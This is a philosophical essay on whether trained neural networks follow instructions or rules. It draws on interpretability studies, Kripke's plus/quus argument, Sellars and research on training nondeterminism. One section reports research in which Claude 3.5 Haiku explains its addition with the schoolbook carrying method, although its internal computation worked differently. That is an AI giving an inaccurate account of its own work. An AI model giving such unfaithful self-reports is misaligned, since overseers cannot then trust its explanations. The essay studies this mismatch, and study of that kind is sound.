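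### Is a file of weights a list of instructions?

There is a reasonable case that a neural network's weights are explicit instructions. While a network runs, the processor reads each weight and multiplies by it, and a different weight gives a different product. Weights are data, but so is a file of Python code when the Python interpreter reads it, and the code that runs a network uses the weights much as the interpreter uses that file. For example, the same code runs a threshold unit whether it computes AND or OR, and only the weights differ.

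A program can be instructed to do something even if none of its individual machine instructions is about that task. Once the computer has translated a payroll program, the program consists of instructions like Turing's instruction to add two stored numbers. None of these concerns tax, yet the program deducts tax because somebody instructed it to. Similarly, a weight of 0.9 directs only a multiplication by 0.9 and has no content about sonnets, but that alone doesn't rule out the possibility that a model is following instructions when it writes one.

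The better objection concerns where the arithmetic comes from. The payroll programmer wrote something like "deduct 20 per cent of pay above the allowance", and another program translated that line into machine instructions, so a statement about tax directs what the machine does. A language model's training text may well include the statement that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but the training code treated it as words to predict, not as an order to carry out.

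Weights are also hard to separate by behaviour. A programmer can delete the line about tax without changing the overtime rules, but a single weight in a large network usually contributes to many behaviours. Samuel's checkers program is between these two cases. Its learned coefficient for advancing men was just a stored number, but it had a clear meaning by itself because Samuel had written the feature it multiplied. Its negative value was close to an explicit preference against advancing men.

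If an explicit instruction is a statement that a system reads and that directs what it does, then a file of weights explicitly supplies the numbers for the arithmetic, and the behaviour is at most tacit in it. Clark and Clapin's criterion, ease of use, would draw the line elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to what somebody told a machine, because a pocket calculator easily uses its circuitry without reading it as a statement.

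Whether an instruction is explicit doesn't depend on who wrote it. The programs from Pelleriti and colleagues' evolutionary runs consist of explicit instructions to the computer, even though a language model wrote them. A trained network may contain a definite procedure that nobody wrote and that appears nowhere as a list of steps. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it does.

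### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*). They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. At first the network did well on the sums it had seen and badly on the others, as a table of stored answers would. Much later in training, it got the others right as well.

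By then it had a method, which the researchers reconstructed from its weights and internal activity. The network represents each number as an angle, by means of a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two angles, approximately, by these identities:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The sum 8 + 7 on a clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866, and those of 210° are −0.866 and −0.5. The cosine of the combined angle is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and its sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to an angle of 90°, which is three o'clock.

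The network gives every possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. For an answer at angle *C*, the score is cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*, which equals cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) and reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match. In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

That margin is narrow, and with 113 hours it would be far narrower, because the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network used five rotations at different speeds and added up their scores. Adding a second rotation at five times the speed to the twelve-hour clock shows the effect. The right answer now scores 2, its neighbours drop to 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, score only 1.

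The researchers tested their account by removing parts of the computation. The network could no longer do the task without the five rotations, but removing the other frequencies did not hurt its performance. Nobody had written this method, and few programmers asked for clock addition would think of it. In Cummins's terms, the network represents the combined angle while it works, but it executes the identities without representing them. This does not settle whether the network is following a rule.

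In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues later found that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method from the same training data. Some networks in effect averaged the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines, and some ran more than one method in parallel. McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that these methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The two groups disagree about how finely to describe what the networks do, but both think there is a definite procedure to describe.

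### How Claude added 36 and 59

A small network that only adds is a favourable case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model that had learned arithmetic along with everything else in its training. They asked it for 36 + 59 and traced how features inside the model led to its answer, 95. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

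The model added the numbers by parallel routes. One group of features used approximate sizes to estimate a total of around 92. Another used the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit route resembles an entry in a table of stored answers, and the researchers found the same features active in text that did not mention addition but where the next number depended on a sum.

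They then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how children learn to add 36 and 59 at school, but the researchers found no such steps behind the answer. In their account, the model had learned to describe sums from explanations that people wrote, while training had separately shaped the way it does them, so its description need not match its method.

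This evidence is limited because the researchers traced the routes through a substitute model, built to imitate Claude's internal computation with more readable parts, and got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also concerns a short sum that the model answered at once. Still, it shows that a model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. A payroll program's instructions can be read from a printout, but a language model's explanation of how it did something is another output of the same weights, so somebody has to check it against the model's internal computation.

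If the model writes out the carrying before it gives the total, however, the written digits become part of its input. Later steps can then read them, so they are explicit by Dennett's definition. They explain the total only if it depends on them, which a researcher can test by changing a carried digit and checking whether the total changes.

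## Following a rule and merely conforming to it

Nanda and colleagues showed that a network can have a definite procedure for adding. That leaves open whether the network follows a rule when it adds or merely conforms to one. Mars conforms to Kepler's laws, but nobody thinks it follows them. Ruth, a clerk in a benefits office, does follow a rule when she rejects claims that arrive more than thirty days late because a regulation sets that limit.

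The regulation is one of the causes of what Ruth does. If the office changes the limit to sixty days, she will accept claims she used to reject, whereas changing an astronomy textbook will not affect Mars's orbit. The regulation is also a standard for judging her, so if she accepts a late claim, she has made a mistake. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory, nobody thought Mercury had made a mistake, and physicists eventually replaced the theory.

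Ruth's decisions alone don't show that she follows the regulation. Her colleague Tom has never read it. He rejects any claim that looks old to him, and so far he has rejected the same claims Ruth would have. Turing made a similar distinction in 1950. He called stopping at red lights a rule of conduct, which a person can act on and be aware of, and squeaking when pinched a law of behaviour.

A payroll program is like Ruth in one respect, since changing its line about tax changes what it deducts. The line is less clearly a standard for the program, because people blame the programmer when the line is wrong. A trained network may have no such line.

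### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine said that a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides it if the rule is also among the causes, which requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined boys at one Danish school learning English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at another learning it from a modern grammar that allows exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit everything they say, but each grammar guides only the boys who studied it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but guide none of them.

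The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that native speakers have a grammar in mind even though they can't state it. On his view, two grammars could allow the same sentences, yet one could be right about the speakers and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could decide between them. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is right would not help, because the linguists do not yet know what their question means.

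Chomsky usually replied that observable evidence never fully settles a theory in any science, including linguistics. Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, thinks this misses the point, because he reads Quine as denying that there is any fact for the evidence to settle. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, also finds Chomsky's answers inadequate, but acknowledges that most people think they succeeded. Quine's wording was milder than Cain's reading suggests. He allowed that an inquiry might convince him that speakers have one grammar in mind rather than the other, if someone first clarified the criteria.

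Cain answers that a speaker's rules depend on how the part of the brain that handles language works. How a system works is easier to check in a neural network. Zhong and colleagues' networks did clock arithmetic by different methods, and researchers can tell such methods apart by examining and altering the computation, even when the answers are the same. So there is a fact about which procedure a network uses. But this doesn't show that the network follows a rule, because a heart also pumps blood in a particular way and nobody thinks it follows a rule about pumping.

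Being able to state a rule doesn't show that the rule guides behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the schoolbook rule for carrying, which fitted its answer to 36 + 59, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had calculated the answer differently.

### Why following can't always mean consulting a rule

Even Quine's schoolboys cannot consult a rule for everything they do. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to grant that if he accepts those two claims, he must accept the conclusion. The Tortoise has Achilles write this down as another premise and asks why he should accept the conclusion now, and months later Achilles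 is still adding premises.

Gilbert Ryle applied the same reasoning to action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, considering the rule would itself be something a person could do intelligently or stupidly. To do it intelligently, he would have to consider another rule, and so on, so he could never begin to act.

In a computer, the regress ends in the hardware. A line of Python needs an interpreter, and the interpreter consists of machine instructions that the processor carries out. But the processor's adding circuit, like a pocket calculator's, does not look up a rule for adding. Jerry Fodor used this feature of computers to answer Ryle. He argued that consulting a rule can explain what somebody does, as long as the consulting breaks down into steps simple enough for a mechanism to carry out without consulting anything.

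Fodor's answer seems right, and Ruth is an example because she looks up the thirty-day limit. But Ryle's argument shows that all rule-following depends in the end on something that works without following a rule, such as a circuit or a trained habit. So a trained network doesn't differ from Ruth merely because some part of it works without a stated rule.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

In §§185–242 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write number series on command. When told to keep adding 2, he writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. He thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction again, but the pupil may also understand the explanation in an unexpected way.

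*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) gives a numerical example of the difficulty. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 16, because they double each time. Somebody who adds 2 and 4 alternately would write 10. The formula 1165*n*³ − 6989*n*² + 12814*n* − 6988 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when *n* is 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 7004.

Wittgenstein argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. People learn through examples, practice and correction to apply a rule as others do, and this shared custom determines what counts as applying it correctly. A standard that only one person could apply would not work, because whatever seemed right to that person would then be right.

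A whole community can apparently make a mistake, which is a problem for the view that correctness comes from shared custom. If everybody forgot the same carry in an enormous sum, it would be natural to say that they had all got it wrong. Someone who holds this view can reply that the community would withdraw its answer after checking. But then correctness depends on what people would agree to under better conditions, and it is hard to say which conditions are better without already knowing the right answer.

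### Plus and quus in a small network

Saul Kripke developed these passages into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Maria has only ever added numbers below 57, and she now answers 125 when somebody asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, give the definition:

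*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Maria has done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about Maria makes it true that she meant plus, and he concludes that there isn't one.

A neural network trained on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 can stand in for Maria. Plus and quus give the same answer to every sum, so both have zero loss, and the data cannot make any training step favour one over the other.

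The network's output for 57 + 68 depends on its design. Suppose it has a separate input for each number in each position. Each input is 1 if its number is present in that position and 0 if it isn't, and the output is the sum of the weights on the inputs that are 1. The update rule from the AND example multiplies the error by the input, and the inputs for 57 and 68 are 0 throughout training, so their weights never change. If all the weights started at zero, the trained network gets every training sum right but outputs 0 for 57 + 68.

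Now suppose the network takes the two numbers as quantities, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and rounds to the nearest whole number. Training stops when every rounded answer is right, at which point both weights happen to be 1.001.

| Sum | Output before rounding | Network's answer | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | 50.05 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | 112.112 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
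| 57 + 68 | 125.125 | 125 | 125 | 5 |
| 300 + 300 | 600.6 | 601 | 600 | 5 |

The most obvious reply to the sceptic is that what Maria means by "plus" depends on how she is disposed to answer questions, including ones nobody has asked her. She would say 125, so she does not mean quus. Likewise, anyone can run the network and find that it does not compute quus.

Kripke answered that dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that Maria would die before she finished reading them, so there is always another function that agrees with addition on every sum she could answer. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If Maria regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional reply implies that she means a function for which her answers are correct, and so she never makes a mistake. A defender can say that she would give the right sum if she had unlimited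 time and made no slips, but "right" here means right for addition, and the defender was trying to prove that she meant addition. Kripke's deeper complaint was that a disposition concerns what Maria will do, whereas what she means determines what she ought to do.

The network with weights of 1.001 illustrates the problem about mistakes. Its answer of 601 could be a mistake in addition, or a correct answer for the function "multiply the total by 1.001 and round". We already know both weights and every step of the calculation, so no further discovery about the network could settle which it is. The problem about finiteness does not affect every network. Nanda and colleagues' clock has a limited number of sums, and researchers can run them all.

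Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on its designer's intentions, not on its physical make-up alone. The designer here wanted sums, so 601 is a mistake. Engineers normally talk this way, but the sceptic can point out that the designer has also done only finitely many sums, and ask what fact makes it true that she meant addition when she labelled the data.

Kripke's solution relied on the community. Other people count Maria as meaning plus as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, and no further fact about her alone makes it true that she means plus. According to Cain, Chomsky directed his reply mainly at this solution and not at the sceptical argument, and *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* judges the reply inadequate. The solution does have difficulty with children, since a child who says "sleeped" seems to be following a rule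 for the past tense even though none of the adults around her accepts the word.

### Behaviour that exists because of a pattern

Wilfrid Sellars described a kind of behaviour between Ruth's and the planet's. In *Some Reflections on Language Games*, he considered the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. He thought a version of the regress plainly refuted it. To obey a rule about a word, a child would first have to understand the rule, and to understand it she would already need a language.

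Sellars's solution was that a child can behave as the rules require, and do so because of the rules, before she understands them. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) calls such behaviour pattern-governed. It fits a pattern because the tendency to fit it was reinforced and the tendency to depart from it was extinguished, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. Sellars compares this to the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped. Tom's decisions would not count as pattern-governed, because they merely happen to match the regulation, and neither would Mars's orbit, because nothing selected it for being an ellipse.

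People can do the selecting too. Parents who want a child to say "This is red" when she sees something red will encourage her when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. Sellars distinguishes rules about what ought to be from rules about what somebody ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock can't obey that rule, but its keeper can obey a related one, that he ought to wind and adjust it. Similarly, the child's speech ought to be a certain way, and her parents ought to train her to speak that way. She conforms to the rule about how her speech ought to be because her parents obey the rule about what they ought to do.

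Adults' perceptions, inferences and decisions to act remain pattern-governed. Sellars's example of such an inference is Jones, who says that all men are mortal and goes straight on to say that no non-mortals are men. Smith instead works out that being entitled to the first statement entitles him to the second, and then makes both. Sellars says only Jones is inferring one from the other. Smith is reasoning about what he may say. As the child grows up, she also learns to talk about language, so that she can criticise other people's speech and her own, and eventually train others.

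The unit that learned AND fits Sellars's description well. Training changed its weights whenever its output differed from the label, and it now gives 1 for (1,1) because of that history. But his category does not include everything the unit acquired. Its first input has a larger weight than its second only because of the order of the examples, and nothing reinforced that difference. The chess program's early queen moves are excluded for the same reason, if they were a side effect.

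In the example with the mistyped label, the trainer had AND in mind, but the unit learned to copy its first input because that matched the labels. Her intention affected the unit's behaviour only through the labels she typed. It also affects how we judge the result, since copying the first input is wrong only because she wanted AND.

A researcher who evolves a walking robot wants it to go a long way. If the winning controller drags one leg, it may do so because dragging helped earlier versions go further. The dragging would then be pattern-governed, though nobody had it in mind. The robot does what the researcher wanted when it covers the distance, but dragging its leg neither keeps nor breaks any rule of hers. Lehman and colleagues' digital organisms have no trainer. Their behaviour can still be pattern-governed, as the bees' is, but whether there is anything they ought to do depends on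 whether selection alone can set a standard, as theories of proper function claim.

Language models provide examples of both kinds. A model usually makes verbs agree with their subjects because each step of training on text made the next word in that text more probable, and in most text the verbs agree. The engineers may not have thought about verbs, and most of the people who wrote the text were not trying to train anybody. If a company later pays people to compare the model's replies and tells them to mark down rude ones, these raters are more like the child's parents. They obey a rule about what to do, and as a result the model conforms to a rule about how its replies ought to be.

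Sellars says that the trainer knows the rules of the language. Quine's point about native speakers makes this doubtful for many of the rules children learn. Few parents could state the rule for ordering adjectives in English, for example, though they might notice if a child broke it. So human upbringing is also a mixture of rules that trainers have in mind and patterns they pass on without thinking.

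Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves on which his account of meaning depends. A related difficulty is that selection doesn't determine a unique pattern any more than past use does. Reinforcement on sums below 57 strengthens plus and quus equally, so Kripke's question applies to "the pattern that training selected for" as much as to "the function Maria meant". Sellars explains how behaviour can exist because of a pattern without the learner understanding it, but he doesn't give the sceptic a fact that determines which pattern it was.

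### Whether language models follow rules

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the finite training data in place of Maria's past sums. They tested models on addition with more digits than in the training examples. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to the training length and collapsed beyond it. Six methods from the literature for improving performance on longer numbers often helped, but none removed the collapse. Someone who knows how to add also makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but Barman and colleagues would expect that person's accuracy to decline gradually.

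This is good evidence that those models had not learned a procedure that works for any length, but it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion, because even a model that added million-digit numbers perfectly would have given only finitely many answers. Barman and colleagues accept that success on a further set of examples proves only mastery of that set. They recommend testing whether a model can form a general function from a particular problem and apply a procedure repeatedly. These tests are more informative, but a sceptic could reinterpret their results too.

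Other authors deny that language models follow rules, however well they perform. The philosopher Gubelmann had argued that training on human feedback brings models into practices governed by norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this because a model does not understand the reward as a reason, cannot consider whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for what it produces. On Sellars's account, the same is true of a small child whose parents are teaching her to say "red". So the objection may show that a model is not a full member of a linguistic community, but it doesn't show that the model merely conforms to rules in the way Mars does in its orbit.

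Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models don't follow rules, regardless of what they understand. In his view, following a rule means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if they stop accepting your word. People assess a language model's output, but the model has no such position. No behaviour could show that it had one, because the test concerns its standing rather than its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this standing.

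That view is coherent, and it explains why nobody holds the payroll program to account. But if Ruth and a machine reject the same claims for the same causal reason, and both would change their decisions if the limit changed, only Ruth follows the regulation under Fenoglio's test. The test can settle who has to answer for a bad decision, but it doesn't explain why the machine made it, and people who say that a computer does what it was told usually mean to explain its behaviour.

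Barman and colleagues draw a narrower contrast, in that other speakers continually hold a person to a rule, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that a practice of correction determines which answers count as right but does not explain what ability produces them. The contrast is less sharp outside a test, because a user can correct a model during a conversation and a company can retrain it after complaints.

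In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) insist on using the same standard for people and machines. They discuss John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing any Chinese. They argue that if the room's behaviour is no reason to credit it with understanding, similar behaviour is no reason to credit people with understanding. Kripke's argument also applies to people, since it was originally about a person. Anyone who uses it to deny that a model means plus has to explain why Maria does. The usual answer is that she belongs to a community. If so, her membership makes the difference, and the finite training data are not the real objection to the model.

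Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained a much simpler system that had no human text to imitate. Two software agents had to coordinate by exchanging tokens from a set of seven, and each could see only its own state. Training rewarded success at the task and supplied no meanings for the tokens. The agents came to use them mainly to signal their own states, and they learned to detect when the environment echoed back a different message from the one they had sent. Nobody gave the agents a rule for these signals, and they can't state one, so no rule guides them in Quine's sense. Their signalling is pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, because training reinforced it because it succeeded. A follower of Wittgenstein would ask whether detecting a wrong echo counts as correcting a mistake or is just another behaviour that training reinforced.

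## Whether a training run specifies the behaviour it produces

A network's designers write the training code, choose the data and set the random seed, a number from which the computer generates all the run's random-looking choices, such as the starting weights. If these three things determine every weight, the designers might seem to have specified whatever the network does, even if they couldn't describe it.

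Determining, predicting, specifying and intending a behaviour are four different things. Suppose Leila writes a program that shuffles and deals cards for an online game. She sets the seed to 12, and the first card is the seven of clubs. Her code and seed determined that card, since the same code with the same seed will always deal it. She could not have predicted it without running the program. She specified that the deck should contain each of the 52 cards once, so a deck with two queens of hearts would be wrong. But she did not specify the seven of clubs, because any other first card would have been equally correct. She intended to run a fair game. If she had typed 51 where she meant 52, she would have specified a short deck without intending to.

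People can also predict what they neither determine nor specify. Leila knows that some players will leave when they start losing, although she has not asked them to and would prefer them to stay.

### The argument from determinism

The best case for saying that training specifies everything does not depend on what the designers foresaw:

1. The code, the data and the random seed fix the weights, and the weights fix how the network responds to any input.
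2. The designers supplied the code, the data and the seed.
3. Whoever supplies what fixes a behaviour has specified it.
4. So the designers specified everything the network does.

The AND unit fits this argument well because its code produces the same weights whenever it runs on the same labels in the same order.

### Repeating a training run

Training a large network twice with the same code, data and seed often gives different weights. This happens because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

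Engineers train large networks on GPUs, chips that do thousands of additions at once. How the chips group the numbers they add depends on their design and on how many of them share the work. The random numbers also depend on the hardware, since an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from the same seed (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

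Training can magnify tiny rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes, then trained it again with one starting weight changed by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one network was right on 41.27% of test pictures and the other on 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%, but networks with similar final scores can still behave differently. In a larger set of runs, some networks differed only because a software library did not repeat its arithmetic exactly. Pairs of these networks gave different answers on 10.5% of the test pictures, compared with 10.7% for pairs that started with entirely different weights.

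Large language models have the same problem. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about eight billion weights on four GPUs instead of two, leaving everything else unchanged, and the training loss changed. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave exactly the same result.

Using a finished model can introduce further variation, because the weights and the prompt together may not determine the reply. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the reply can depend on how many other requests the server is processing, because this changes the order in which numbers are added.

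Engineers can remove these differences, though doing so can slow the computation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines and got identical replies 1,000 times in a row, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes training routines that always add numbers in the same order, with little loss of speed. Rhyner and colleagues calculated sums exactly, so that their order no longer mattered, and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 training steps. The exact sums made each step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer on larger inputs. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published one.

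A defender of the argument can therefore repair the claim about code, data and seed by adding the hardware and the order of the arithmetic. The repaired claim is true of some runs and could be made true of others. But engineers choose the number of GPUs to finish on time, not to express a view about how the model should behave. Repeatability also seems to be the wrong test of whether designers specified a model's behaviour. By that test, the designers of Open-1B specified its behaviour, but the designers of a similar model trained with ordinary software did not. It is hard to see why a fixed order of addition should make that difference.

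### What the designers supplied

The claim that the designers supplied everything is true only in a loose sense. Open-1B learned from web pages, computer code and mathematical text, most of which people wrote for other purposes, and a random number generator determined which source each document came from. A defender can say that the designers supplied the collection by choosing it, as a publisher supplies the poems in an anthology without writing them.

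That seems fair, but designers can supply a text without adopting it as a requirement. A large collection of web pages will include claims that vaccines are safe and claims that they are poison. The designers supplied both, and a model's answer about vaccines can't satisfy both. If the designers have a standard for such answers, it must come from somewhere other than the collection.

Seeds are usually arbitrary, so it would be strange to treat one as a statement of what somebody wants. The exception is when a developer trains a network with fifty seeds and keeps the version that performs best on blurred pictures, because she has then chosen the seed for its effect on behaviour.

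### The millionth digit of pi

The designers did not know what the network would do, but that is no objection to the argument, because people can specify what they do not know. Anna did so when she asked a clerk for the first prime number above a million. A programmer who asks a program for the millionth decimal digit of pi has also specified it, because the definition of pi leaves only one right answer. That answer is 1, and if a bug made the program print 7, a second program could show the mistake.

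Leila's code determined that the seven of clubs would be dealt, just as his code determined the digit, and neither of them knew the result in advance. But if an electrical fault had dealt the three of hearts instead, no player would have had grounds for complaint, because nothing except Leila's shuffle picks out the seven of clubs. The digit is different because the definition of pi determines the right answer independently of any program that calculates it.

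A trained network can resemble either program, depending on the input. When the AND unit receives two ones, the correct output is 1, whatever its weights are. But AND is not defined for an input such as (1, 0.4), so neither this unit's output of 1 nor the textbook unit's output of 0 is wrong. According to the argument from determinism, one designer specified the 1 and the other specified the 0, so each output is correct by definition. If no output could have been wrong, it is hard to see what the designer has specified.

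A repeatable training run can specify a model's weights, but that does not show that it specifies the right answers. If an auditor correctly replays a step of Open-1B and gets different weights from the published ones, somebody has made an error or cheated. A defender can therefore reply that the run sets a standard which something could fail to meet. But if a model gives Lyon as the capital of France, a perfect replay will produce the same weights and the same wrong answer. The answer is wrong because the capital is Paris and the designers wanted true answers, not because anything went wrong in the training.

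### How many rules fit the labels

When the inputs are simple, it is possible to calculate how much a set of labels leaves open. With *n* inputs that can each be 0 or 1, there are 2^*n* possible cases. A function gives 0 or 1 for each case, so there are 2^(2^*n*) functions. Labelling *m* distinct cases fixes *m* of the answers and leaves the others free, which gives:

number of functions that fit the labels = 2^(2^*n* − *m*)

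Suppose a form at Ruth's benefits office has four yes-or-no questions, so there are sixteen ways to fill it in. Her supervisor marks ten of these "accept" or "reject" and does not mention the other six. That leaves 2^6, or 64, possible rules that agree with all ten marks. For each unmarked form, 32 of these rules accept it and 32 reject it, so the marks alone give no reason to accept or reject it.

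For AND there were two inputs and four labels, so the formula gives 2^0, or 1, which is why writing out the whole table specified the function. A nearly complete table can still leave a vast number of functions open. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions can be filled in 1,048,576 ways, and if staff labelled a million of them, the number of rules that fit would still have more than 14,000 digits. A finite set of sums likewise leaves open whether the function is plus or quus.

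In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects to drawing conclusions from numbers like these, mainly the conclusion that AI will almost certainly be dangerous because so few of the possible minds would be friendly to people. He replies that training does not pick a mind at random but makes small changes to something that already exists, under objectives and data that come from people. He is right that the count gives no probabilities, since a network trained on the ten marked forms may be far more likely to learn some of the 64 rules than others. But whether the marks specify a rule depends on which rules they exclude, and they exclude none of the 64.

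### Whether choosing an architecture is an instruction

Which of the 64 rules a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to learn some rules rather than others. These come from the architecture (how the network is put together), the training procedure and the starting weights.

Suppose we give the threshold unit only three labels: 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and 1 for (1,0). Two functions fit these labels, OR and XOR, which differ only in their output for (1,1). The unit settles at 0, 1 and 1, which is OR, and so gives 1 for (1,1), a case it was not trained on. A single threshold unit could not have learned XOR, but a larger network could have learned either function. With four inputs, a single unit can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions, so choosing a single unit excludes most functions before training begins.

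Whether the designer has thereby told the unit to give 1 for (1,1) depends on why she chose it. If she chose it because she knew it could not compute XOR, it is reasonable to say that she specified the answer. If she chose it because it needed little computation, she determined the answer without specifying it. Engineers sometimes choose an architecture to impose a requirement. For example, they use convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of a picture, partly so that the network will recognise a cat anywhere in the picture.

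Designers usually have much less control than this. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that researchers cannot precisely describe how architectures differ except by testing them, and that they match architectures to datasets largely by trial and error. If a designer picks an architecture because it scored well, the same reason would apply to another architecture that scored equally well but behaves differently elsewhere.

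Some preferences come from earlier training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that networks already trained on other data can have entirely different inductive biases from untrained ones. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models that had to infer a function from examples tended towards rougher functions than people would expect, and that further training could shift this tendency. Probably nobody asked for the roughness. So an engineer who trains an existing language model on ten labelled forms may get a rule that depends on preferences that neither she nor the model's original developers chose.

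### How much a reward can convey

Many systems learn from rewards instead of labels. In 1950 Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number applied. Each one is like the answer to a yes-or-no question, so *k* of them can distinguish at most 2^*k* behaviours. To pick out one of the 65,536 true-or-false functions of four true-or-false inputs, a teacher needs at least sixteen answers, one for each combination of inputs.

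Turing imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. Identifying one character out of 26 letters and a space takes up to five questions, so a line of thirty characters could take 150. Turing wrote that the child would "feel very sore indeed", and concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels for giving orders in a language.

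A numerical reward can carry more information than a yes or no, and a language model has already received an enormous amount of information from text before anyone rewards it. But Turing's limit still matters for specification, because someone who teaches only by reward cannot have specified more than the rewards conveyed, however detailed the pupil's behaviour becomes. Extra rewards also add nothing if they only repeat the same information. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting on a red mat, and has never seen a mat of any other colour, can't learn from a thousand biscuits whether the colour matters.

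### Fifty networks that differed only in their seeds

Turing expected that a very large number of behaviours would satisfy a teacher. Seventy years later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much such behaviours can differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

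Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. If *β* is 0.5 and *D* is 5, the rate is 0.3 per day. If *β* is 0.4 and *D* is 10, the rate is also 0.3. The early figures fit both pairs equally well, but in a standard model the first leads to a peak with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of *D* determined which pair the training procedure returned. Unlike the 0.4 given to the AND unit, the forecast has a right answer, which can be checked once the epidemic has peaked.

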